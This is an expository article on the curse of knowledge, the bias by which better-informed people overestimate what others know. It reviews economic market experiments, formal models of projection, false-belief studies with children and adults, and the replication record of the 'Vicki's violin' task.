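# The curse of knowledge: how better-informed interpreters misjudge what others know

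## What is the curse of knowledge, and why does it matter for interpreting other people?

The curse of knowledge is the tendency of a better-informed person to overestimate how far a less-informed person shares their knowledge. Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein (2016), in *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief*, illustrate it with eleven-year-old John and his six-year-old sister, Maggie, at Christmas. Maggie has written three letters to Santa Claus and plans to leave him cookies. John knows that their parents bring the presents and cannot understand how his sister could believe anything else. Her letters make sense given what she knows, but John misreads her because he has trouble setting aside a fact she has never learned.

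Adults make the same mistake in their work. *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) reviews research which found that teachers overpredict what their students know, across many ages and subjects. Doctors face a similar problem when judging what a patient already understands about a medicine. Researchers can detect the bias with ordinary quiz questions, because people who know an answer expect more of their peers to get it right than people who don't know it do. Warning people about the bias does not eliminate it.

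### Origin of the term

The name comes from economics. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) introduced it in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* and credited the decision researcher Robin Hogarth with suggesting it. They challenged economists' usual assumption that when one side of a deal knows more than the other (asymmetric information), the better-informed side can work out exactly what the other side thinks and profit from the difference. On that view, a dealer who knows that a used car has a hidden fault will charge whatever an unsuspecting buyer would pay.

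Camerer and colleagues argued that the dealer may fail to ignore the fault and may lower the price as if buyers could see it. The curse is that the dealer then loses money by knowing more. The buyer pays a price closer to what the car is worth, so the dealer's error can make the market as a whole work better. When the economists had informed students trade on what uninformed students had forecast, the bias shrank but did not disappear. Psychologists had studied the effect before it had this name, notably Baruch Fischhoff, who in 1975 examined how learning the outcome of an event changes people's view of what others would have predicted.

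### The formal model

The 1989 paper also expressed the bias mathematically, which lets researchers measure its strength. An information set is everything a person can draw on when making a particular judgment. The less-informed person has the set I₀, and the better-informed person has the set I₁, which contains everything in I₀ and more. X is what both people are estimating, such as a company's earnings or whether an event happens (1 if it does, 0 if it does not). E(X | I₀) is the best possible estimate of X from I₀ alone, and E(X | I₁) is the best possible estimate from I₁. For an event, each estimate is a probability.

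The better-informed person now has to estimate the other person's estimate. In symbols, that is E[E(X | I₀) | I₁]. A theorem of probability, the law of iterated expectations, fixes the right answer:

E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = E(X | I₀)

Someone who has I₁ also has everything in I₀, so they can redo the less-informed person's calculation from the same inputs and reach the same result. Their extra information is relevant to X, but not to what someone without it would conclude about X.

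A forecaster under the curse lets the extra information in anyway, and reports

w E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) E(X | I₀)

Here w is the curse weight, which measures how far the forecaster's guess moves from the uninformed judgment (w = 0) to the informed one (w = 1). Suppose a newspaper reader sees a short summary of a lawsuit and gives the plaintiff a 40% chance of winning. A lawyer who has read the same summary, and also a damaging email the reader hasn't seen, puts the chance at 90%. Asked to predict the reader's estimate, the lawyer says 60%. The guess is 20 points above the reader's estimate, out of a gap of 50, so w = (60 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.4. The formula then gives 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 40 = 60. With a weight of 1, the lawyer would have predicted 90%, as though the reader had also seen the email.

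The curse can pull a guess in either direction, so it differs from optimism or a general habit of guessing high. If the email had favoured the defendant, the lawyer would have guessed too low a number for the reader. The weight w is undefined when the informed and uninformed estimates are the same, and when they are close together, a small error in the guess produces a large w. An average weight also doesn't show how individuals differ. In a group with a mean weight of 0.4, everyone might drift two-fifths of the way, or a minority might project everything they know while the majority project nothing.

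The law gives the right answer only if the better-informed person knows what information the other person has. Suppose the lawyer thinks there is a 40% chance that the reader has seen the email. The sensible prediction is then 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 40, which is again 60%, but this time the lawyer has made no mistake. A weight above zero is therefore clear evidence of the curse only when the guesser knows that the other person lacks the information, so experimenters usually tell participants outright that the other person lacks it.

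### Hindsight bias, egocentric bias and false belief

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, once an outcome is known, how predictable it was beforehand. Camerer and colleagues treated it as the curse of knowledge applied to one person at two times. I₀ is what the person knew last year, I₁ is what the same person knows today, and I₁ distorts the person's reconstruction of I₀. Ghrear and colleagues describe two main ways of studying the bias. In a memory design, people make a prediction, learn the outcome, and then try to recall what they predicted. In one early study, people rated the likelihood of various results of President Nixon's upcoming visit to the Soviet Union, such as an agreement on a joint space programme. After the visit, their memories of those ratings had shifted towards what had happened. In a hypothetical design, people learn the outcome first and then estimate what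 they, or a peer, would have said without it.

When the hypothetical question concerns a peer, hindsight bias and the curse of knowledge are hard to tell apart. Birch, Stewardson and colleagues (2025) note in *Targeting cognitive biases to improve social cognition and social emotional health* that psychologists sometimes call the curse of knowledge "hindsight bias". But hindsight bias requires an outcome and a time before it, while the curse of knowledge requires only two people who know different amounts, as John and Maggie do.

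The curse of knowledge can apply to knowledge of other people's beliefs as well as knowledge of facts. In *States of Affairs and States of Mind*, Keysar and colleagues (1995) asked people to predict what a buyer would do in a negotiation over a firm. The participants knew the firm's true value and what the seller's agent believed it to be worth, which was a different figure. The buyer knew neither. Both pieces of information affected the predictions, which suggests that people who learn what a third party thinks may expect others to act as if they had learned it too.

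Egocentric bias is the wider tendency to let one's own perspective influence judgments about another's. The curse of knowledge is a form of it that affects people who know something but not people who don't. If people simply projected their own state of mind, those who did not know something would overestimate how many others were ignorant of it. Ghrear and colleagues report an experiment that tested this with children aged three to five. The children saw sets of toys, each with something special inside, and learned that Percy, a puppet, had looked inside one set and not the other. On half the trials the children saw the contents as well. Children who knew what was in the toys overestimated what Percy knew. Children who did not know did not overestimate his ignorance, and they judged him more accurately than the children who knew.

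Much of the research with children uses the false-belief task, in which the child must predict what someone will do based on a belief the child knows to be false. In the classic version, the child watches Sally put a ball in a box and leave. Anne then hides the ball under a basket, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look when she comes back. Three-year-olds tend to say under the basket, where the ball is, but by age five children tend to say the box.

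A child may answer wrongly for at least two reasons. The child may not yet understand that people can have false beliefs, or may fully understand this but still be swayed by knowing where the ball really is. Ghrear and colleagues separate the two with a variation in which Sally leaves chocolates in the cupboard and, once she has gone, her mother announces that she will hide them somewhere. An onlooker can tell that Sally now has a false belief about where the chocolates are, but doesn't know their true location and so doesn't have to set that knowledge aside.

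It is still unclear how closely the two abilities are related. One study of three- to five-year-olds found that children who did well on hindsight tasks also did well on false-belief tasks, even after the researchers controlled for age, language and the ability to inhibit a response. More recent work has found that the two abilities develop differently with age, and Birch and colleagues conclude that they appear to be independent. They add that reducing the curse experimentally improves performance on false-belief problems. The simplest interpretation is that the bias makes false-belief tasks harder but is separate from the skill they were designed to measure.

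### Why a wrong belief leads to a wrong motive

A better-informed interpreter is a person or system that explains or predicts someone's words or actions while knowing relevant facts that the person doesn't know. When such an interpreter misjudges what the person knows, that mistake usually leads to others because of how people explain actions.

In 1963, the American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the standard account of how to explain an action, which is to cite something the person wanted and a belief about how acting in this way would serve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Donald Davidson* uses the example of flipping a light switch. The person wants the light on and believes that the switch turns it on. Without both the desire and the belief, the hand movement makes no sense. An observer sees only the action, and the belief they attribute to the person limits which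 desires could explain it, so an error about the belief carries over to the desire.

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* gives the example of a colleague who walks three blocks to an expensive café when the office has a free coffee machine, and infers that the colleague must care a great deal about good coffee. The inference works if the colleague knows about the machine. If the colleague started on Monday and nobody has mentioned it, the walk shows only a wish for coffee. An observer who has used the machine for years, and forgets that newcomers may not know about it, will credit the colleague with a preference that may not exist. Similarly, Sally walks to the box because she wants her ball, but someone who assumes she knows it is under the basket has to suppose that she wants something else.

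People can misjudge intentions in a similar way. In an extension of the light-switch example, the person who turns on the light also alerts a prowler in the bushes. The person meant to turn on the light but didn't know anyone was there, so alerting the prowler was unintentional. A neighbour who had watched the prowler arrive, and assumed the householder had seen him too, could easily mistake the light for a deliberate warning.

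The difficulty is greatest with speech, because an interpreter needs some idea of what a speaker believes to tell what her words mean, but often can learn what she believes only from those words. If Sally says that her ball is in the box, and the listener thinks she knows it is in a basket, the listener must decide that she is lying or joking, or that she uses "box" to mean a basket. Davidson approached this circularity through the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter should take a speaker's beliefs to be largely true and coherent by the interpreter's own standards.

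The curse of knowledge may distort how people interpret political disagreement. Beattie and Beattie (2023), in *Political polarization*, imagine an American who opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq, partly because United Nations inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction. If this person tacitly assumes that supporters of the war know this too, ignorance will not seem like a possible explanation of their view. The remaining explanations are unflattering, such as a wish to control Iraq's oil.

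Their experiments give this account mixed support. In one, 942 American partisans read either a neutral text about government departments or an invented report of bribery at the Department of Homeland Security. The report included the claim that almost nobody else had heard of the case. Those who read it then gave slightly colder ratings to people who saw no need for more investigation of corruption, 2.27 against 2.53 on a scale from 0 to 10. Beattie and Beattie concede that merely thinking about corruption might have produced this difference. In another experiment, 600 participants rated a political opponent who either knew or did not know the facts behind their own position. The ratings were practically identical.

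The gap was much larger when 152 people rated both kinds of opponent side by side. On a scale where higher numbers meant harsher judgments, they gave an average of 7.92 to opponents who knew their facts and 5.72 to opponents who didn't. Opponents in general had scored about 7.5, close to the first group, which Beattie and Beattie take to mean that people assume by default that their opponents know what they know. That is plausible, but participants had chosen issues that mattered to them, and when an issue is well publicised, many opponents really will have heard the main facts.

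The last experiment is the most informative about interpretation. All 200 participants learned that an opponent, "Jessica", did not know the facts that supported their view. Half of them also read a short explanation of how gaps in knowledge, or differences in values, can lead people to disagree. That half liked her more, 5.22 against 4.40 on a ten-point scale. The explanation may have just put readers in a more tolerant mood. But if it worked by making them consider what Jessica didn't know, then people who learn that someone lacks a fact do not reliably use that gap to explain the person's views unless prompted.

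## Do money, feedback and market competition remove the bias?

At the start of their 1989 paper, Camerer and colleagues listed three reasons for economists to doubt that the curse of knowledge mattered outside psychology laboratories. Participants with no money at stake may not have tried hard to be accurate. They hadn't found out how far off their guesses were, so they couldn't learn from their errors. And psychology experiments have no market, where people with better judgment might influence prices more than people with worse judgment. Camerer and colleagues designed an experiment with payment, feedback and trading, and measured how much of the bias remained.

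### The 1989 experiment

In the first stage, 51 students at Wharton, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, predicted the 1980 earnings per share of eight real but little-known companies. For each company, they read a page from Value Line, a firm that publishes reports for investors. The page gave ten years of annual earnings, three years of quarterly earnings and comments from January 1980 on the company's prospects. The box for the 1980 figure was blank. Students earned $1 for each prediction within 10% of the true figure.

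Two months later, 18 other Wharton students formed two markets of nine traders each. They read the same pages, but with the actual 1980 earnings filled in. For each company, they traded an asset that paid the average of the 51 forecasters' predictions. The traders knew this rule but not the average, so to price the asset correctly they had to estimate what people without the 1980 figure had predicted.

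Traders called out bids and offers in two short sessions per company. They could sell assets they did not own and pay the dividend on them later (short selling), so anyone who thought a price was too high had a way to profit from it. Before, between and after the sessions, each trader wrote down an estimate of the forecasters' average and earned 25 cents if it was within 10%. The experimenters announced the true average before moving on to the next company.

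One of the companies, the energy and chemicals firm Diamond Shamrock, shows how knowing the answer could mislead a trader. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. According to the Value Line page, buying a coal producer had reduced 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share, and the effect should be smaller in 1980. A trader who knows the 1980 figure can add 30 cents to $3.37, get $3.67, and assume that any careful reader would have done the same. But the page also included warnings of a recession, a forecast that chemical sales would soon fall, and concerns about the supply of crude oil to the company's refineries. Someone who hadn't seen the 1980 figure had no particular reason to single out the 30 cents.

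If the traders had ignored the actual earnings, prices would have settled at the forecasters' average. If they had assumed that the forecasters knew the earnings too, prices would have settled at the earnings themselves. Prices settled in between, and the data ruled out both extremes. A general reluctance to pay much for a risky asset can't explain this, because the actual earnings were higher than the forecasters' average for some companies and lower for others.

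The bias shrank a little with trading. It was smaller in the second session than in the first in 11 of 13 comparisons, but only four of those differences were statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10% level. Traders' written estimates moved clearly towards or away from the forecasters' average 131 times, and 83 of those moves were towards it.

### Separating money, feedback and trading

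To find out what trading added, the economists gave the same judgment task to 32 MBA students at the University of Chicago, who worked alone. They all knew the 1980 earnings and earned $1 for each guess within 10% of the forecasters' average. Thirteen also learned the true average after each guess.

This feedback made no overall difference. The students who received it were clearly less biased for one company but more biased for some others. With only 13 people and eight companies, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The evidence on money is weaker still. Camerer and colleagues concluded that incentives do not reduce the bias, but they paid everyone, so they had no unpaid group for comparison. The bias persisted when people were paid about a dollar a guess, but it may have been larger without payment.

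Trading appeared to help more. The traders' final estimates showed about half as much bias as those of students working alone. Madarász (2012) later reviewed the evidence in *Information Projection* and put the bias at about 60% for individual judgments and 30% for market prices, or curse weights of 0.6 and 0.3. The pattern was less consistent across companies. The traders were significantly less biased for three of the eight, though one of those results passes the usual 5% threshold only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that trading made the bias worse. For two companies, including Diamond Shamrock, the traders were slightly more biased than the individuals.

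To check whether the Chicago students were just bad at guessing what Wharton students would say, the economists asked another 31 Chicago students to guess the forecasters' average without seeing the 1980 earnings. Their guesses varied but were not systematically too high or too low, which is good evidence that knowing the earnings caused the first group's error.

Competition may not have caused the improvement among traders. The traders came from a different school and had taken part in market experiments before, and students were not randomly assigned to trade or to work alone. Before writing down a final estimate for a company, each trader had also made two others and sat through two trading sessions, while the students working alone guessed only once. Experience or the chance to reconsider could explain some of the difference.

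### Did the less biased traders lead the market?

Camerer and colleagues suggested that the market might have corrected mistakes because the less biased traders knew they were less biased and traded more, and the others learned from their bids and offers. Markets are also commonly said to correct mistakes by driving the people who make them out of business, but that was unlikely to happen in a short experiment.

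Traders seemed to have some idea of how good their judgment was. When the experimenters later asked them to rank themselves on how accurately they had estimated the forecasters' average, their answers matched their true ranks fairly well, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.78 in the two markets. But by then they had seen their results for all eight companies, so they may have known less about their accuracy while trading.

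The less biased traders were only slightly more active. The economists ranked the nine traders in each market from −4 (most biased) to +4 (least biased), using the estimates they made before trading began. If everyone had been equally active, the average rank of the trader behind each bid, offer or acceptance would have been zero, but it was 0.30. The four least biased traders took 55.8% of the actions, excluding those of the middle trader, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This imbalance is unlikely to be an accident, but it seems too small to have halved the bias by itself.

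Traders who made more accurate estimates did not reliably profit more from trading. The correlation between a trader's earnings from accurate estimates and profits from trading was 0.39 in one market and −0.03 in the other.

### Can the mistake make markets work better?

The used-car dealer who loses money by knowing about a hidden fault may also ease adverse selection, in which unequal information drives good products out of a market. Suppose half of all used cars are sound and worth $8,000, while the other half have a hidden fault and are worth $4,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay about $6,000 for any car. Many owners of sound cars will refuse to sell at that price, leaving mostly faulty cars on the market.

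Now suppose the seller of a faulty car has a curse weight of 0.5. The price is then $5,000, halfway between what the buyer would pay and what the car is worth. If all sellers price this way, prices start to reflect quality that buyers can't see.

Whether this helps the market depends on how buyers respond. The same mistake leads the seller of a sound car to ask for $7,000, and a buyer who sees nothing special about the car may not buy it. Camerer and colleagues expected sellers under the curse to overprice good products as well as underprice bad ones. But they could not test what happens when informed sellers meet uninformed buyers, because every trader in their markets had the same information.

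Bargaining is a more direct case. Camerer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one person knew how much money there was to divide and the other did not. The informed person's best strategy was to offer the same amount whatever the total, but people offered more when the total was larger. That mistake benefits the uninformed side, but both sides can lose if the bias makes negotiations fail. *Negotiation under the curse of knowledge* (Pierrot, 2019) varied what players knew in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. It found that the curse can increase the number of failed negotiations. One plausible reason is that a player who knows the sum is large may think a modest offer is greedy, forgetting that the person who made it didn't know the total.

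### Do people pay for information that misleads them?

If people knew that a piece of information would distort their judgment, they could choose not to receive it. *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) tested whether people make that choice.

Their first experiment had 166 students. Fourteen of them tried to solve a puzzle that required a sudden insight, for a reward that started at $6 and fell by a cent a second. Six succeeded within the ten-minute limit. The average time was 422 seconds, counting each failure as the full 600. Another 99 students predicted how long a randomly chosen solver would take, and about half of them had seen the solution. They earned a cent for every second they predicted, but nothing if their prediction was longer than the solver's time. The researchers compared this to the situation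 of an inventor who wants to keep improving a product but must launch it before a competitor does.

Students who had seen the solution predicted an average solving time of 216 seconds, compared with 281 for those who hadn't. Both predictions were much too low, and knowing the solution accounts for only about a third of the informed group's error. The informed students also earned less, $1.46 against $1.77, although the difference was only marginally significant.

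The remaining 53 students chose whether an informed or an uninformed predictor would determine their own pay. On average they expected informed predictors to earn more, $3.43 against $2.77, and 33 chose an informed predictor. If students had no preference, a majority of that size would occur by chance about one time in ten. Those who chose informed predictors earned much less than the others, but luck in how the researchers paired people explains a good part of that gap. The researchers also simulated 1,000 other pairings, and choosing an uninformed predictor paid better in 744 of them.

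The second experiment produced a larger effect. Sixty-six business students watched short clips that alternated between two nearly identical pictures, such as a helicopter with and without its shadow. Only 20% of those who had to find the difference themselves found it. The students then estimated what percentage of uninformed classmates would spot it, and could earn up to $10 for an accurate answer. Those who hadn't been told the difference guessed 30% on average, while those whose instructions revealed it guessed 58%. Someone who assumed that everyone had read those instructions would have guessed 100%, so the informed students had a curse weight of about 0.4 on the 1989 scale.

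For one clip, each student received an envelope containing the answer and could open it by giving up a 50-cent bonus. Nineteen of the 66 did. They guessed 55% on average and earned nothing from their predictions, while those who left the envelope closed guessed 35% on average and earned an average of $1.49. About 5% of students opened the envelope when this was their first clip, compared with 40% when they had already seen one or two others. Experience with the task may have made the answer seem more useful than it was.

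Students who found the answer themselves were no more accurate than students who had read it, even though they knew how much effort it had taken. Thirteen students spotted a difference that nobody had told them about, and on average they guessed that 63% of their classmates would spot it too.

In the third experiment, 59 new students made six choices between a guess by an informed person from the second experiment and a guess by an uninformed one. They received whatever the chosen guess had earned, less a 10-cent fee if the guesser was informed. Before the fee, informed guesses earned an average of 40 cents and uninformed ones $1.17. From the third round on, the students also learned after each choice what percentage of people had spotted the difference. The share choosing informed guessers fell from 34% in the fourth round to 27% in the fifth and 19% in the sixth. Feedback seems to have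 helped, but some students still paid the fee for guesses that earned less on average.

Loewenstein and colleagues also describe a small study that Colin Camerer, one of the 1989 authors, reported in 1992. Camerer auctioned the actual earnings figures from the original experiment to 18 people. At first most offered money for the figures, but after four rounds very few did, and some wanted to be paid to take them.

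These results are compatible with the failure of feedback in 1989 because they concern a different skill. The Chicago students already knew the earnings and had to ignore them. In the later studies, people had to learn that the information was not worth buying, and they could see how much money it made or lost. People can learn not to buy information without learning to disregard it once they have it. The practical lesson is to decide who should make a prediction before giving everyone the answer.

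That advice doesn't apply to every kind of question. Loewenstein and colleagues used problems whose solutions seem obvious in retrospect. With trivia questions, learning the answer often improves people's predictions, because a surprising answer is a sign that few others will know it.

### Information projection

The 1989 model describes how far a person's estimate drifts, but not what the person believes about other people's information. Madarász's theory of information projection supplies such a belief. In this theory, people realise that others may not know what they know, but they overestimate the chance that others do. If the true probability that someone else has a piece of information is p, a person who has it believes that the probability is

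(1 − ρ)p + ρ

where ρ (rho) measures the strength of the bias, from 0 (none) to 1 (certainty that the other person knows). If there is a 25% chance that a colleague has read a memo, someone who has read it and has a ρ of 0.4 will put the chance at 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4, or 55%.

For the lawyer who has seen a damaging email, a curse weight of 0.4 and a ρ of 0.4 both give an average prediction of 60% for the newspaper reader's estimate. But in Madarász's model, the lawyer expects the reader to say either 40% or 90% and to act on that estimate. Because more information helps people get what they want, a person who projects information will also overestimate how well others can achieve their goals. The 1989 model does not generally imply this.

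Madarász uses a dinner party to show how this leads to unfair judgments of character. Alex will cook either fish or meat for Tanya. There is a 50% chance that he is kind and wants to cook her favourite, and a 50% chance that he is selfish and will cook his own, which is equally likely to be either dish. His only hint about what Tanya likes is right two-thirds of the time. A kind Alex therefore serves her favourite two-thirds of the time, and a selfish Alex does so half the time.

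If Tanya understands this, the right dish raises her estimate that Alex is kind from 1/2 to 4/7, and the wrong one lowers it to 2/5. If she instead projects fully, she assumes Alex knows her taste and thinks a kind host would never get it wrong, so the right dish raises her estimate to 2/3 and the wrong one lowers it to zero. The right dish appears 7 times in 12, so her average estimate is 7/12 × 2/3, or about 39%, when it should be 50%. Tanya will tend to think worse of her hosts than they deserve because she forgets that they are guessing.

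The same reasoning applies to anyone who reviews a decision with information that emerged later. A small tumour is much easier to find on the original X-ray once the reviewer knows where a large one developed. A reviewer who assumes it was as easy to see at the time will see a missed tumour as incompetence and a correct diagnosis as routine, and so will underestimate the radiologist on average.

Madarász predicts that doctors who expect this will order too many tests that duplicate what a reviewer will learn later, such as an MRI scan of a broken bone that an X-ray has already shown well enough. He also predicts that they will avoid tests whose results become clear only in retrospect, such as an ambiguous mammogram that a reviewer could later read as an obvious warning. Closer scrutiny can then make care worse. Madarász cites research in which most physicians both overused and underused tests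 to protect their reputations. That fits the prediction, but an ordinary fear of lawsuits could produce similar behaviour.

### Judging rivals and employees

Danz (2020), in *Never underestimate your opponent*, tested a related prediction in a competition. Participants saw how some of their competitors had performed on earlier tasks, then chose between entering a tournament against them and being paid for each correct answer. Some participants also had information that made the earlier tasks look easier in hindsight. When a task looks easy, a mediocre score on it looks poor, so competing against the person who earned it becomes more attractive. This information raised the value participants placed on entering by 19%. The additional entrants were mainly low performers who would have done better to stay out.

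People may also realise that others project information onto them. *Projection Equilibrium* (Madarász, 2013) extended the theory to games in which each player has private information. If Judith and Paul are playing cards and both have a ρ of 0.4, Judith believes there is a 40% chance that Paul has seen her cards and a 60% chance that he is the real Paul, who makes the same mistake about her. She therefore expects an average projection from him of only 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, when the true figure is 0.40. Her own bias leads her to underestimate his by 0.16, or ρ². Madarász
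 returned to the subject in a 2025 seminar at the California Institute of Technology, *Projective Thinking in Games*.

Madarász, David Danz and Stephanie Wang tested this with principals, who judged the performance of agents. In *Biases of Others* (2014), they report that better-informed principals overestimated how far agents should have acted as if they had the same information. The agents' choices between pay schemes and their estimates of the principals' estimates showed that they anticipated this. In *The Biases of Others* (2018), the researchers compared how strongly people projected with how much projection they expected from others, and found that the two fitted the relationship in the model. An employee may therefore expect a manager to judge a decision with hindsight, but underestimate how much that hindsight will affect the judgment.

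People don't always project, though. Fehrler, Renerte and Wolff (2020) asked participants in an experiment to guess another person's type. Participants' own type was relevant evidence, so some projection was reasonable, and the experimenters made it conspicuous to encourage this. They still found little excessive projection, and between 50% and 70% of participants ignored their own type. A person's type is different from a fact that someone else lacks, so this doesn't contradict the experiments with earnings and puzzles. But it suggests that people who project what they know onto others don't necessarily project everything about themselves.

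## How much does an adult's own knowledge distort judgments about another person's false belief?

It is hard to guess what a stranger will forecast, or how long a puzzle will take them, even without extra information. A false-belief task is much easier because participants know exactly what the other person saw and missed. If adults' answers are still biased towards what they themselves know, uncertainty about the other person is unlikely to be the reason. But adults almost never get the classic story of Sally and her ball wrong, so researchers had to design tasks that can detect a slight bias as well as an outright mistake.

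### Vicki's violin

The best-known of these tasks is from *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (Birch and Bloom, 2007). Birch and Bloom gave 155 Yale undergraduates a short story with two pictures. In the first picture, a girl called Vicki stands in a room with a sofa and four containers, coloured blue, purple, red and green. She puts her violin in the blue container and goes outside to play. Her sister Denise then moves the violin and rearranges the containers. In the second picture, the red container stands where the blue one was. The students wrote down the percentage chance that Vicki would look first in each container when she came back.

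The story had three versions, which differed by only a few words. Denise moves the violin to the red container in one, to the purple container in another, and to "another container" in the third. About 50 students read each version. In all three, Vicki left her violin in the blue container and doesn't know that anyone has touched it. If the three groups gave different answers, the likely reason was what the students themselves knew.

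Students who knew that the violin was in the red container gave Vicki a 34% chance of looking there first, compared with 23% for those who didn't know where it was and 19% for those who knew it was in the purple container. Knowing that the violin was in the red container also lowered the rating for the blue container, where Vicki had left it, from 71% to 59%. All three groups still thought the blue container was her most likely choice. Someone who projected their knowledge completely would have given the red container 100%, so the rise from 23% to 34% gives a curse weight of about 0.14.

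Knowing that the violin was in the purple container made much less difference. Students who knew this gave the purple container 6%, compared with 2% among those who didn't know where the violin was, and the difference was not statistically significant. They gave the blue container 73%, almost the same as the uninformed group did.

Birch and Bloom concluded that knowledge distorts the judgment only when there is a plausible reason for the other person to act as if they shared it. Vicki might go to the red container out of habit, because it stands where she left her violin. Even the uninformed students thought this was fairly likely. A student who knows that the violin is in the red container may give that reason more weight than it deserves. Vicki has no similar reason to try the purple container, so a student who knows that the violin is there has no such reason to overweight. Earlier research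 on hindsight had also suggested that the bias depends on how plausible an outcome seems.

The evidence for this explanation was weaker than the evidence for the bias. Ratings for the purple container were so close to zero in every group that the study could easily have missed a small effect. Birch and Bloom also did not report a test of the difference between the 34% and the 19%. That comparison is the most informative one because both groups knew where the violin was, but only one group's knowledge matched a plausible action.

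### Seven larger experiments

In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) set out to use the violin task to measure how well individual adults reason about other minds. When their first experiment found no effect, they ran six more to find out how large the effect was. The seven experiments included 3,074 people, who were either students at the University of Illinois or online workers in the United States.

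Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt compared their results with the original using Cohen's d, an effect size that divides the difference between two groups' averages by how much individuals within the groups typically vary. The original 11-point difference between students who knew the violin was in the red container and students who didn't know where it was gives a d of 0.47. The 15-point difference between those who knew it was in the red container and those who knew it was in the purple one gives a d of 0.65. The researchers call the first difference the knowledge effect and the second the plausibility effect.

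The average ratings for the red container were as follows.

| Experiment | People | Knew it was in red | Did not know | Knew it was in purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 155 | 34% | 23% | 19% |
| 1 | 460 | 22.8% | 23.2% | 19.7% |
| 2 | 527 | 33.4% | 22.2% | 30.7% |
| 3 | 319 | 28.9% | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| 4 | 304 | 24.3% | 22.3% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 305 | 27.0% | 21.0% | 22.3% |
| 6 | 242 | 30.9% | 28.2% | 22.1% |
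| 7 | 917 | 22.1% | 16.5% | 16.3% |

In six of the seven experiments, people who knew the violin was in the red container rated that container higher than people who didn't know where the violin was, but the difference was statistically significant in only two of them. Combining all seven, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt estimated the knowledge effect at d = 0.20 and the plausibility effect at d = 0.24, both less than half the original size.

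Only the second experiment reproduced the original 11-point gap, but it gives a reason to doubt what the gap means. People who knew that the violin was in the purple container rated the red one almost as highly as people who knew it was in the red one. A fourth group read a version that says Denise rearranges the containers but doesn't mention her touching the violin. They gave the red container 28.6%, also significantly higher than the uninformed group's rating. Neither the purple-container group nor the fourth group believed that the violin was in the red container, so projecting that belief onto Vicki can't explain their answers.

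The seventh experiment is the most convincing evidence for a real effect. It had about 300 people in each group and varied the order of the containers, so people did not always rate the red one first. The gap was 5.6 points, and a difference that large would very rarely occur by chance in a sample this size. People who knew the violin was in the purple container rated the red one almost the same as people who didn't know where it was, as Birch and Bloom's explanation predicts.

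### A smaller effect or a failed replication?

Later papers, such as *Rethinking Egocentric Bias* (O'Connor, Lucas and Riggs, 2023), often describe these experiments as a failure to replicate. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt also use the phrase, but they mean specifically that the original study would have had less than a 33% chance of detecting a real effect as small as the new estimate. With about 50 people in each group, the original study's chance of detecting such an effect, known as its statistical power, was roughly 17% for the knowledge effect and 22% for the plausibility effect.

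By that rule the replication failed, but Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt found an effect in the same direction as the original, and their combined data make chance an unlikely explanation. They describe the effects as apparently real but small. The original study probably overestimated them, as small studies with significant results often do, because when the true effect is small, only an unusually large difference in a small sample will reach significance.

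Smaller replications can't settle the question because they would usually miss an effect of this size. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt calculate that a study would need 394 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.20. Bridgers and Frank, in *Replication of 'The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning about False Beliefs'*, tested 225 people in total and found no significant knowledge effect. Abutto (2023), in *Replication of study 'The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs'*, analysed answers from 374 American college students. Those who knew the violin was in the red container gave that container an average rating of 24.0%, compared with 20.5% among those who didn't know where the violin was. If knowledge had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven.

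Abutto calls the effect negligible (d = 0.09), but that calculation put the people who knew about the purple container on both sides of the comparison. Comparing only the two relevant groups gives about 0.19, nearly the same as Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt's estimate. Abutto also combined the original study with three student replications and found an average difference of 4.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 8.5). This figure is less reliable because Abutto had to reconstruct some of one replication's numbers from incomplete information.

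FORRT's *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a single student attempt and marks it as failed. It omits the small effect found in much larger samples.

### Where do the extra points come from?

The ratings for the four containers have to add up to 100%, so a higher rating for the red container means a lower total for the others. If knowledge makes people worse at recognising Vicki's false belief, most of that drop should be in the blue container's rating, as it was in the original study. In Abutto's data, people who knew that the violin was in the red container rated the blue one slightly higher than uninformed people did, at 65.7% against 59.5%. The difference wasn't significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the one expected under a curse of knowledge.

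The red container's extra points came instead from the green and purple containers. Uninformed people gave those two a combined 20%, while people who knew about the red container gave them about 10%. Someone who reads only that the violin is in "another container" may be less sure what the question means, and may spread their percentages across the containers. Someone who knows where the violin is can ignore two of the four. The red container would then gain a few points even if nobody had become less aware of what Vicki believes.

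In *A curse of knowledge or a curse of uncertainty?*, Samuel (2022) used a story in which a man puts a ball in one of four boxes and later returns to find them rearranged. Samuel tested whether people would take the man's perspective more accurately if they spoke two languages, or if they had first worked out which hand he was holding something in. O'Connor and colleagues count these high-powered experiments as another failure to replicate the original effect. In the fourth experiment, participants in one condition gave higher ratings to the two boxes that the story never mentioned, as they did again in the fifth. Samuel suggests that egocentric bias may be more likely when people deliberate, for example because they have to judge something under uncertainty.

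Researchers still use the violin task to study what makes people better or worse at taking another's perspective. *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety* (2026), for example, gave informed and uninformed versions of the story to people who had just completed a writing exercise and a questionnaire about their mood. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt had already concluded that the task is not reliable enough to measure individual differences in adults. Comparing groups is also difficult, because a study would need roughly 3,000 people in each of four groups for an 80% chance of detecting a treatment that halved a knowledge effect of 0.20.

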